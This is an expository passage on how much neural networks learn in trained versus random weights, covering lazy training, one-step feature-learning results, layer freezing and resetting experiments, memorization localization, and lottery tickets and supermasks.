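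A network with fewer units doesn't always have fewer trained weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a network has a million hidden weights to train, about as many as the random-feature model has in its readout. Training the hidden units takes far fewer weights when the target depends on only a few directions. For the square of a single sum w*·x, a few trained units with a few thousand weights would be enough, while the random-feature model would still need about a million.

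Even at infinite width, the amount of data limits what a random-feature model can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel methods which treat all directions alike can learn at most a degree-ℓ polynomial from fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, where d is the input dimension. These results assume inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. Images and text are far from uniform, so the exponents may overstate what random features need on real data.

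### Lazy training

A network can be fully trainable and still behave almost as if its features were fixed. A small linear example shows how. Take one input x and m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m)·(a₁·w₁ + … + a_m·w_m)·x

Every weight starts at 1 or −1, with half the products aᵢ·wᵢ equal to 1 and half equal to −1, so the output starts at 0. Suppose the target is x. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that raises the sum, and a change of about 1/(2√m) in each is enough to fit the target. This is about 25% of each weight's starting size with 4 units and 0.5% with 10,000.

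When the weights move so little, a straight-line approximation describes the whole of training. Writing θ for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends only on the input and the random starting weights. It is a list of fixed random features, one for each weight, and training only sets their coefficients θ − θ₀. The inner product of two such gradients, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(y; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates and extends this result.

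In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behavior lazy training and traced it to scale, with width as just one way to produce it. Almost any model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if that output is multiplied by a large enough number, because tiny changes in the weights then change the output a lot.

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data from a small network with three hidden units. Networks with small starting weights learned the directions of those three units. Networks with large starting weights were lazy. They also reached nearly zero training loss, but their hidden weights stayed close to their starting values and didn't line up with the three directions. With 100 inputs, error on new data rose as the starting weights became larger. Convolutional networks for image recognition also did worse when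 the researchers made them lazy, so lazy training probably doesn't explain their success.

In lazy training, however, both the hidden layer and the readout learn, and in the linear example they contribute equally. Returning every wᵢ to its starting value after training would reduce the output from x to x/2, even though those weights had changed by only 0.5%. An experimenter who looked for learning by measuring how far each weight had moved would probably miss the hidden layer's contribution.

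The extra trainable weights also raise the limit by only one polynomial degree. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a lazy network with between d and d² hidden units can learn quadratics if its hidden layer is trained, while a random-feature model of the same width can learn only linear functions. But the lazy network has d times as many trained weights, and the two kinds of model have about the same approximation error for a given number of trained weights.

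### What the first gradient steps add

Feature learning begins when the hidden weights move enough to change what the units respond to. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied the start of this process by taking one gradient step on the hidden weights, freezing them, and fitting the readout to fresh data with ridge regression. In their analysis, the number of examples, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units N grow in proportion, so N is far below d² and ordinary random features can learn only the linear part of the target.

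The first gradient turns out to be very simple. To a close approximation, it moves every hidden unit along the same vector,

v = (1/n)·(y₁·x₁ + … + y_n·x_n)

by an amount proportional to that unit's own readout weight. This v is the average training input, weighted by the desired outputs, and it estimates the direction of the target's linear part. After one step, the hidden layer contains its random starting weights plus one piece of information learned from the data.

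How much this helps depends on the size of the step. Ba and colleagues studied targets that depend on a single direction. With a small step, the error falls below that of the original random features whenever both the target and σ have a linear part, but it can't fall below that of the best linear model. This gain disappears as the network becomes very wide relative to its input. A step about √N times larger changes the hidden weights by an amount comparable to their original size, and the network can learn nonlinear parts of the target too. When σ and the target are both the error function, an S-shaped curve, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to d/n. The proof covers only certain pairs of σ and target, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features will usually take more than one step.

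*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) uses the target's curvature instead. Its targets are polynomials of degree p in d inputs that depend on only r directions. The algorithm first subtracts the target's linear part. The gradient for hidden unit j is then roughly proportional to H·wⱼ, where wⱼ is the unit's random starting vector and H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. Since the target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, H maps any vector into the space spanned by the r relevant directions. The same training step also shrinks the starting weights to zero. This leaves random features confined to r dimensions instead of d, which makes the readout's problem far easier.

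Gradient descent needs on the order of d²·r + d·r^p examples to learn a degree-p polynomial in d inputs that depends on only r directions, whereas fixed features need about d^p. For a fourth-degree polynomial in 1,000 inputs that depends on two directions, that is about 2 million examples instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. The result requires H, the polynomial's average Hessian, to reveal all r directions. When it doesn't, Damian and colleagues estimate that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples for some polynomials that depend on a single direction.

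One test of the prediction used 10 inputs and a target made of a quadratic and a fourth-degree term in one direction, each contributing half the variance. A network with 100 hidden units learned both terms after one training step on the hidden layer, followed by readout training. Random features learned only the quadratic term, even with 1,000 units, and so did the lazy approximation.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyzed a second gradient step in the proportional setting that Ba and colleagues used. If the two step sizes grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step adds ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ directions to the hidden weights. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.45, for example, it adds four. Whether these directions are useful depends on the data. If the second step uses fresh examples, the network can still learn only directions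 in which the target has a linear part, but reusing the first batch lets it also learn directions without one, given suitable step sizes.

The other result drops an assumption shared by all earlier proofs of this advantage, that inputs follow a specific distribution. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, considers rules on strings made of m blocks of m² bits each. A rule is true if at least one block satisfies its own condition, such as "bits 2 and 7 are on and bit 9 is off". A two-layer ReLU network can learn any such rule to any chosen accuracy, under every input distribution, with one noisy gradient step on the hidden layer followed by readout training. The total time is at most exponential in about m^(2/3). A linear readout of any set of fixed features, even carefully designed ones, needs a number of features exponential in m to represent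 all the rules.

Barzilai also shows that, after the step, some hidden units count how many bits in their block differ from a pattern shared by several positive training examples, and the readout combines these counts. The advantage comes partly from the design, because each hidden unit receives only one block, so the network starts with the right grouping of bits. The training time also grows faster than any polynomial in m, so the result establishes a gap in principle rather than a practical method.

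### Where the learned information is

As in a reservoir without feedback, everything a random-feature model learns from the examples is in its readout. The random layer therefore has to be wide, with about a million units for the quadratic in 1,000 inputs. So when a network with a frozen layer fails at a task, the layer may just be too narrow.

Feature learning reduces the number of examples needed by dividing the information between the layers. In the networks of Damian and colleagues, the hidden layer stores which directions matter, and the readout stores what to compute from them. They tested this division by training a network on one function of a hidden direction, then keeping the hidden layer and retraining only the readout on a different function of the same direction. After training on at least about d² examples of the first function, the network needed only a handful of examples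 of the second to do better than a trivial guess. After training on d or fewer, it needed about d³ examples of the second, as it would have with purely random features.

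## Image networks with frozen or reset layers

Researchers have tested what individual layers contribute to image classifiers by freezing them at random values before training or by resetting them after training. The same layer can appear dispensable in one experiment and essential in the other.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Pooling then combines the responses at neighboring positions, for example by averaging them. The most common test datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

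### Random filters

Random filters can work nearly as well as learned ones. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) built a system with two stages of filtering and pooling. With random filters and well-chosen nonlinear functions and pooling, it recognized almost 63% of the objects in Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs, compared with just over 65% with learned filters.

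Two years later, Saxe, Koh and colleagues offered an explanation in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Even with random weights, some combinations of convolution and pooling respond selectively to certain spatial frequencies, largely regardless of where in the image a pattern appears. They attributed a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods to the architecture alone. Designers build general knowledge about images into the architecture, so high accuracy with frozen filters doesn't mean the trained part learned everything the task requires.

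### Training only the scale and shift of each channel

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze every filter and the readout at random values and trained only two numbers per channel. These numbers belong to batch normalization, or BatchNorm, a standard step after a convolutional layer. BatchNorm subtracts the channel's mean μ over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a trained scale γ and shift β:

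output = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

A ReLU usually follows, so with γ = 1 and β = −2, the channel passes on only values more than two standard deviations above its mean, or about 2% of them if they are normally distributed. A negative γ reverses which patterns activate the channel. If γ is close to 0, the output hardly depends on the image, so the channel is effectively switched off.

Most of the networks were residual networks (ResNets), in which a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% accuracy with only 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters trained. Training all of them gave 93.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Accuracy rose with the number of random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Depth helped more than width. A 434-layer network beat a very wide 14-layer one by 7 percentage points, although both had about 30,000 to 36,000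 trained parameters.

ImageNet is harder, so Frankle and colleagues also counted how often the right class was among the network's five best guesses. With only BatchNorm trained, a 200-layer network did this for 32% of images. Training the readout as well raised the figure to 57%, but training the readout alone gave only 2.7%. Many random layers in a row probably leave little that a readout can use, whereas BatchNorm's scales and shifts can adjust the signal at every layer. Results on CIFAR-10 for networks without skip connections fit this explanation. Going from 11 to 19 layers reduced accuracy from 41% to 27% when only the readout was trained, but raised it from 57% to 61% when only BatchNorm was trained.

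Frankle and colleagues tested whether any similar number of trained parameters would do as well by training two randomly chosen filter weights per channel instead of γ and β. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10, and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. Matching BatchNorm on CIFAR-10 took 8 randomly chosen weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. A parameter's position in the network evidently matters a lot. Changing γ rescales a whole feature, while changing one filter weight only slightly alters what the feature detects.

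Much of the learning consisted of switching features off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after ordinary training, and setting them to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy. But small ResNets with about the same number of trainable parameters, all of them trained, were more accurate by as much as 5 to 10 points.

So γ and β can hold enough information to classify most CIFAR-10 images, but they don't necessarily hold it in an ordinary network. Frankle and colleagues also trained everything except γ and β. This lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points in ResNets and not at all in networks without skip connections, so γ and β are almost dispensable when everything else is trained.

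### Training only the biases

Theoretical work supports the idea that training a few parameters per feature can be enough. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2024 proof by Burkholz that training only the normalization layers lets a sufficiently wide and deep network represent a broad class of functions.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, showed that even the scales are unnecessary. They trained only the biases bᵢ of a network with one hidden layer, a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N), whereas a random-feature model freezes the biases and trains the readout weights aᵢ. If σ is the ReLU and the layer is wide enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, some set of biases will approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region to any chosen accuracy.

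The proof starts from a standard theorem that some ordinary network with one hidden layer approximates the target. A wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain a close match for each unit of that network. The matching units get suitable biases, and all other units get biases so negative that they always output 0. The biases select a subnetwork, much as a supermask does. The proof uses enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues present it only as evidence that suitable networks exist.

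In one experiment, researchers froze the random weights of a network with 32,000 hidden units and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, including recognizing digits and items of clothing. On most tasks, the network was about as accurate as a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained parameters instead of about 25 million. Because all seven tasks shared the same random weights, only the biases held what was learned for each task. However, all seven tasks used small grayscale images in ten classes, and may not need many learned features.

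### Resetting a layer after training

If researchers reset a layer after training and test the network immediately, the other layers have no chance to adapt, whereas they can adapt to a layer that is frozen during training. Zhang and colleagues compared re-initialization with re-randomization. They call a layer "robust" if resetting it does little harm and "critical" if resetting it does a lot.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated the comparison on 100 networks trained on MNIST. Each had five hidden layers of 512 units and a readout, and their accuracy averaged 96.8%. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one layer was reset.

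| Layer reset | Loss with its own starting values | Loss with fresh random values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 (readout) | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to about chance. But the networks still classified about 90% of the digits correctly after the readout was reset to its initial values.

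This is possible because the earlier layers can adapt to a random readout. Suppose the readout starts with a random vector for each digit and scores an image by comparing its features with each vector. The earlier layers can reduce the loss by moving the features of every image of a 3 toward the random vector for 3, even if that vector never changes. Resetting the readout to its starting values then does no harm, but replacing them with new random values makes the scores meaningless. The network depends on those starting values even though the readout has learned nothing about digits. A reservoir is the reverse case, in which a trained readout adapts to random features.

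The gap between the two columns therefore measures how much the network depends on the particular random values a layer started with. Even the accuracy drops in the middle column can understate what a layer learned, because accuracy doesn't reflect the network's confidence. Resetting layer 4 to its starting values changed the answer for only about 3% of test images but raised the loss by 0.32, so training that layer had evidently affected the network's confidence more than its answers.

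The distance a layer's weights move during training is also an unreliable guide, as lazy training illustrates. Zhang and colleagues found that robust layers often hardly change, but in their small MNIST network, the distance moved had no obvious relationship to robustness.

Statistics of the trained weights alone are no better at distinguishing robust layers from critical ones. One popular measure, α, describes the distribution of eigenvalues computed from a layer's weight matrix, and its advocates associate values between 2 and 6 with well-trained layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that α could not distinguish robust layers from critical ones, and that some layers had values in that range before any training.

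### Freezing and resetting the same blocks

ResNets respond differently to resets. A block with input x outputs x + F(x), so replacing the weights in F changes little if F(x) is small compared with x. Zhang and colleagues found that they could replace the weights in many blocks, even with fresh random values, without much loss in performance. The critical blocks, where resets did more harm, tended to be the first in each stage of the network, where the image is reduced in size and the skip connection is not a simple copy.

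They then applied both designs to every block after the first in each stage. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified.

| Network and dataset | Normal training | One block reset, on average | All blocks frozen before training | All blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| 152 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
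| 50 layers, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

In the 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one block after training barely changed accuracy, and freezing all of the blocks from the start lowered it by less than one percentage point. Resetting all of the blocks after training lowered it far more. The trained network therefore relied heavily on what these blocks had learned, even though a network could be nearly as accurate without training them.

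The joint reset doesn't prove that the blocks stored a lot of knowledge, because it also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. Single resets can understate how much a block stored, because other blocks may compensate for the one that was reset. The damage also depends on which blocks are reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset every other block instead, they could reset about half of a deep ResNet at once with much less damage.

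Comparing frozen blocks with removed ones shows whether the random features were useful. In the 152-layer network, these features did not help on CIFAR-10 but cut the error on ImageNet by nearly 6 points. In the 50-layer network, keeping the random blocks was worse than removing them on both datasets, so they evidently interfered with the trained layers. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without batch normalization, which made them considerably less accurate than usual on ImageNet, so the exact figures may not carry over to modern networks.

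### Is the location of critical layers fixed by the architecture?

Zhang and colleagues thought that one could usually tell which layers were robust from the architecture alone. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024), Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues tested fifty networks that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images but different training methods. They gave one layer at a time fresh random values and measured how much the output probabilities changed, on a scale from 0% (no change) to 100%.

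No layer was dispensable in all fifty networks. One convolutional layer scored 36% on average but 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method of altering the training images. Training on images designed to fool the network made early layers more critical. The first layer and the readout were critical in every network. Some scores are rough because a few layers gave very different results from one random draw to the next. Even so, the pattern is strong evidence that findings about one network's layers may not apply to another with the same architecture. The experiment used only fresh random values, so it shows which layers each network relied on but not which learned the most.

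The finding that some layers matter far more than others has held up outside image recognition. In speech recognition, *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) found more robust layers in larger models. Returning a layer to its starting values gave only slightly better results than giving it new random ones. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reset single feed-forward layers in an image transformer and in GPT-2, and found that resetting the first layer did far more damage than resetting any later one. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that giving one layer of GPT-2 new random values often had a negligible effect.

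### Where classifiers memorize images

Resets can also help locate particular memories. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the common belief that networks memorize unusual examples in their last few layers. This belief was based on earlier work by Baldock, Stephenson and others. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. No general rule predicts these labels, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them.

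Maini and colleagues found that the mislabeled images, 10% of the data, contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as the other 90%, and that no layer stood out. They then reset single layers to their values from before the 30th pass through the data, which usually left the memorized labels intact, even though the networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by that pass. The layers that did matter were at different depths in different architectures, and they mattered for correctly labeled images too.

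Their most informative test combined resetting with freezing. They reset one layer to its initial values, froze the rest, and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though retraining had not included those images. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce the memorized labels. If the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because the layer may have stored them or retraining may have found a different solution. When one layer of an MNIST network was retrained, for example, accuracy on the wrong labels exceeded 70% partway through but ended below 10%.

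Memorization looked more concentrated at the level of individual channels. Maini and colleagues switched off channels one at a time, starting with the most important for a given image, until the network's prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one, and the channels were spread over many layers. These results don't establish that five channels store the memory. A mislabeled photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the network's wrong prediction.

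Maini and colleagues also showed that training can put memories in a chosen place. They kept some channels always active and gave each training image a few others that were active only when that image came up. After training on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, switching off the image-specific channels reduced how often the network reproduced those labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because of ambiguous or unusual images, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Like gradient masking, this method controls where memories go, but it doesn't show where ordinary training puts them.

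More recent work complicates earlier findings by showing a clear difference between layers. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a 20-layer ResNet to fit the combined set. They then simplified one layer at a time, keeping only the directions in its weight space to which the network's output was most sensitive. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized labels. In the last layer, no number of directions preserved accuracy on ordinary images without also preserving the memorized labels.

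This is the opposite of what the belief about last layers predicts, but it is compatible with the retraining results. Recognizing a noise image may depend on fine details of the first layer that ordinary images don't need, even if later layers hold the link between the image and its label. Changing the first layer would then disrupt the memory even though the memory is stored elsewhere. The result also depends on which data is used to measure sensitivity. In a second experiment with 10% wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues could separate memorized from general knowledge in a late layer more clearly when they used correctly labeled images than when they used the full training set.

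Memorized images are also hard to localize in image generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) found different inputs that make a model reproduce the same training image but produce very different activity in every type of layer examined. The paper calls the apparent locality of memorized images an illusion. Deleting the neurons active for one input may therefore leave the image retrievable through another.

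## Lottery tickets: learning by choosing which random weights to keep

Freezing or resetting a layer treats all its weights alike, whereas pruning deletes individual weights by setting them to zero and holding them there. Researchers have long been able to prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they gave the remaining weights new random values and trained the sparse network again, it usually learned poorly.

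### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found sparse networks that do learn well from the start. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random starting values for all the weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended up smallest in magnitude.
4. Return each surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the surviving weights alone.

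They usually repeated steps 2 to 4, deleting about 20% of the surviving weights each time. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave less than 4%. If the final sparse network matches the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps, it is a winning ticket. The hypothesis is that dense, randomly initialized networks contain such tickets in general.

The smallest test used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST. A ticket with 21% of those weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the best tickets from three small convolutional networks were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

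As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the pattern of surviving weights, called the mask, but drew new starting values. With 21% of the MNIST network's weights remaining, the redrawn version took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The mask alone therefore doesn't explain a ticket's success. But it may be enough under milder pruning. One large image network could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match its original accuracy when trained from redrawn values.

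Frankle and Carbin found that the surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that tickets trained about as well with redrawn starting values, as long as each weight kept its original sign. This worked even when they set every surviving weight in a layer to the same constant, with its original sign. A ticket therefore needs only one random bit per weight from its starting values, along with a mask that suits those bits. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty moving a weight across zero, which would explain why a wrong sign does so much harm.

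### Why larger networks needed a head start

The original procedure often failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), a pruned ResNet-50 restarted from its original values reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the full network. Redrawing the values gave 73.4%, so keeping the original ones made almost no difference.

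The remedy, called rewinding, was to return the surviving weights to their values at an early training step k instead of step 0. To find out why this helps, the researchers made two copies of a network at step k and trained both to the end on the same images in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions. If the mixtures are about as accurate as the copies, both copies ended in the same region of weight space, and the network was already stable at step k. If the mixtures are less accurate, the order of the images still affected which region the network ended in.

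Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. The small MNIST network was stable from the start. A pruned 20-layer ResNet became stable after 500 of its 63,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, and a pruned ResNet-50 after five of its 90 passes through ImageNet. Rewinding to about these points produced sparse networks that were as accurate as the full ones. Randomly pruned networks of the same size fell short of that accuracy no matter which step they were rewound to.

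In the first 500 steps, only 0.8% of training, the network processed 64,000 images (128 per step), more than one complete pass through CIFAR-10. Weights rewound to that point are no longer random and already contain information about the data. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues therefore stopped calling these networks winning tickets.

Large networks can still have tickets at step 0. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a training method that was stable from the beginning and could then rewind large networks to their starting values. Their experiments also suggest that tickets retrain to the same regions that the full network had reached. On this account, the mask reflects where the first round of training led, and pruning could not have found the ticket without that training. A later variant, described in *Find A Winning Sign* (2025), keeps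 the surviving weights at their trained values and rewinds only the learning-rate schedule.

### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that pruning tends to delete weights that training was already moving toward zero. Setting such a weight to zero moves it roughly where training would have, so they described masking as a form of training. To see how much masking alone could achieve, they applied masks to networks whose weights they never trained.

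An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right. Masking it, which sets some of its weights to zero, raised its accuracy even though the pattern of zeros was its only information about digits. Accuracy was nearly 40% with a mask that kept the weights that were largest after an ordinary training run, and about 80% with one that favored large weights whose sign had also stayed the same. Replacing the weights that survived the second mask with plus or minus a constant raised accuracy to 86%.

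Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask directly. They froze every weight at its random value and gave it a trainable number m. At each step, the weight stayed in the network with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and gradient descent adjusted m. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the best version of each kind of mask.

| Network and dataset | Untrained weights, mask taken from a trained network | Untrained weights, trained mask | Trained weights |
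|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 37.4 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 39.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 41.0 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, made the search work at a larger scale. Their algorithm, edge-popup, replaces the random sampling with a ranking. Each weight w_uv, which connects unit u to unit v, has a score s_uv, and the network uses only the top-scoring k% of weights in each layer. After each batch of images, the scores change by

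s_uv ← s_uv − α·(∂L/∂I_v)·Z_u·w_uv

where α is the learning rate, L is the loss, I_v is the total input to unit v and Z_u is the output of unit u. The product Z_u·w_uv is what this connection adds to I_v, or would add if it were switched on. Suppose raising I_v would lower the loss, with ∂L/∂I_v = −0.5. If Z_u = 2, w_uv = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the score rises by 0.03. A weight of −0.3 would lose 0.03 instead. Deleted weights also receive updates, so they can return if they would consistently help.

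On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues started with a wide 50-layer ResNet of 69 million random weights and kept 30% of them. They trained no weights, not even the BatchNorm scales and shifts, which can be enough to classify images when trained alone. The remaining network reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained 34-layer ResNet with slightly more weights than the 30% kept. Training the whole wide network normally gave 78.1%. Accuracy also depended on how the random weights were distributed. The network that reached 73.3% used weights that were plus or minus a single constant in each layer, while normally distributed weights gave only 68.0%.

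The search took at least as much computation as ordinary training. It adjusted 69 million scores over 100 passes through the data, then kept only a record of which ones were in the top 30%.

### Building a chosen weight out of random ones

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains an untrained subnetwork about as accurate as a trained network. This is now known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a version of it for ReLU networks in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020).

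Their proof imitates a trained network one weight at a time. Suppose the target network multiplies an input x by w. The random network has an extra hidden layer here, and each path through that layer multiplies x by a random weight a, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by another random weight b. A path with positive a passes on only positive inputs, and a path with negative a only negative ones. One path of each kind, both with a·b close to w, together give roughly w·x for every input, so the mask can delete the others. Repeating this for every weight approximates the whole target inside a random network twice as deep.

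Choosing which random weights to keep requires a wider network than training the weights does. The chance that a random path falls within ε of the required value is proportional to ε, so finding a match takes on the order of 1/ε tries. Pensia, Rajput and colleagues greatly reduced this number in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) by adding several random weights together instead of looking for a single good one.

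To see the difference, leave out the ReLU and suppose the target weight is 0.37. Six random numbers between −1 and 1 are

0.83, −0.58, 0.21, −0.94, 0.47, 0.66

Suppose six parallel connections have random weights, and the target is a combined weight of 0.37. The closest single weight is 0.47, which is off by 0.10. Deleting the second, third and sixth connections leaves 0.83 − 0.94 + 0.47 = 0.36, which is off by only 0.01. Getting this close with a single random weight would take about 100 draws on average.

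Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each extra number doubles the count, so 20 numbers have about a million. The best subset's sum then typically misses the target by a few millionths. The number of draws needed to get within ε of the target therefore grows only with log(1/ε). Pensia and colleagues prove that a random network twice as deep as the target network, and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the target's width and depth, almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target well. They also show that, for two-layer networks, pruning needs nearly that much width.

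These theorems guarantee that a good mask exists but provide no fast way to find it. Choosing the best subset of numbers is computationally hard in general, and Malach and colleagues show that finding the best subnetwork is too. Methods such as edge-popup work well in practice but are not guaranteed to find the best mask.

Deleting single weights is also more powerful than deleting whole units. Malach and colleagues prove that a two-layer network is about as powerful as a random-feature model when only whole hidden units can be deleted. Such a network therefore can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU unit in the hard cases that Yehudai and Shamir identified. Deleting individual input weights avoids this limit because it changes what a hidden unit detects, so that a unit with a thousand random inputs can become one that responds to a single input.

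Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to transformers in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. They proved that a random attention layer with H heads and input dimension d very probably contains an approximation of any attention layer with the same input dimension, if the random layer's keys and values have a dimension on the order of d·log(H·d^(3/2)). With 16 heads and 1,000 input dimensions, the logarithm is about 13, so the random layer needs keys and values with about 13,000 numbers each, ignoring constants. The result also covers whole transformers, but only those without the normalization layers that practical language models have.

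### How much a mask can hold

The information in a mask has a simple upper limit. There are "n choose k" ways to keep k of n weights, so the choice can contain at most log₂ of that number in bits. Keeping 3 of 10 weights allows 120 choices, or 6.9 bits, and keeping 5 of 10 allows 252, or 8.0 bits. For a large network that keeps a fraction p of its weights, the limit is close to

−p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

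bits per original weight. This equals 1 when p is one half, 0.88 at 30% and 0.08 at 1%.

The masked ImageNet network had 69 million random weights and kept 30% of them, so its mask contains at most about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask and a single seed number are enough to store the whole network, because software can regenerate the random weights from the seed. A trained 34-layer ResNet with the same accuracy takes up about 700 million bits when stored at the usual 32 bits per weight. None of the masked network's weight values depend on the images, so apart from general design choices, everything it learned about ImageNet fits in the mask's 61 million bits.

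The same counting explains the logarithm in the proof by Pensia and colleagues. Choosing which of six random numbers to keep provides six bits, enough to pick out one of 64 values. Halving the error takes about one more bit, and so about one more random number. Selection specifies the target weight digit by digit, much as ordinary training stores it in the weight itself.

Edge-popup works best when it keeps 30% to 70% of the weights. The number of possible subnetworks may help explain this, since Ramanujan and colleagues note that it is largest when half the weights are kept. It isn't the whole explanation, because keeping 30% worked best on ImageNet. *Slot Machines* (2021) went beyond one bit per connection by giving each connection K fixed random values and learning which one to use, a choice worth log₂K bits. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.0% with two options and 98.2% with eight.

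### Was the knowledge already there?

The learned knowledge is in the choice of which random weights to keep. These results are often taken to mean that the random network already contained the skill and training only revealed it. Zhou and colleagues write, correctly, that a network at initialization already contains powerful subnetworks. But Pensia and colleagues prove that a single random network can contain approximations of every target network of a given size at once. Such a network contains one subnetwork that recognizes cats and another that calls every cat a dog. Nothing in the random weights shows which is right, just as nothing in a list of all ten-digit numbers shows which one is a friend's phone number.

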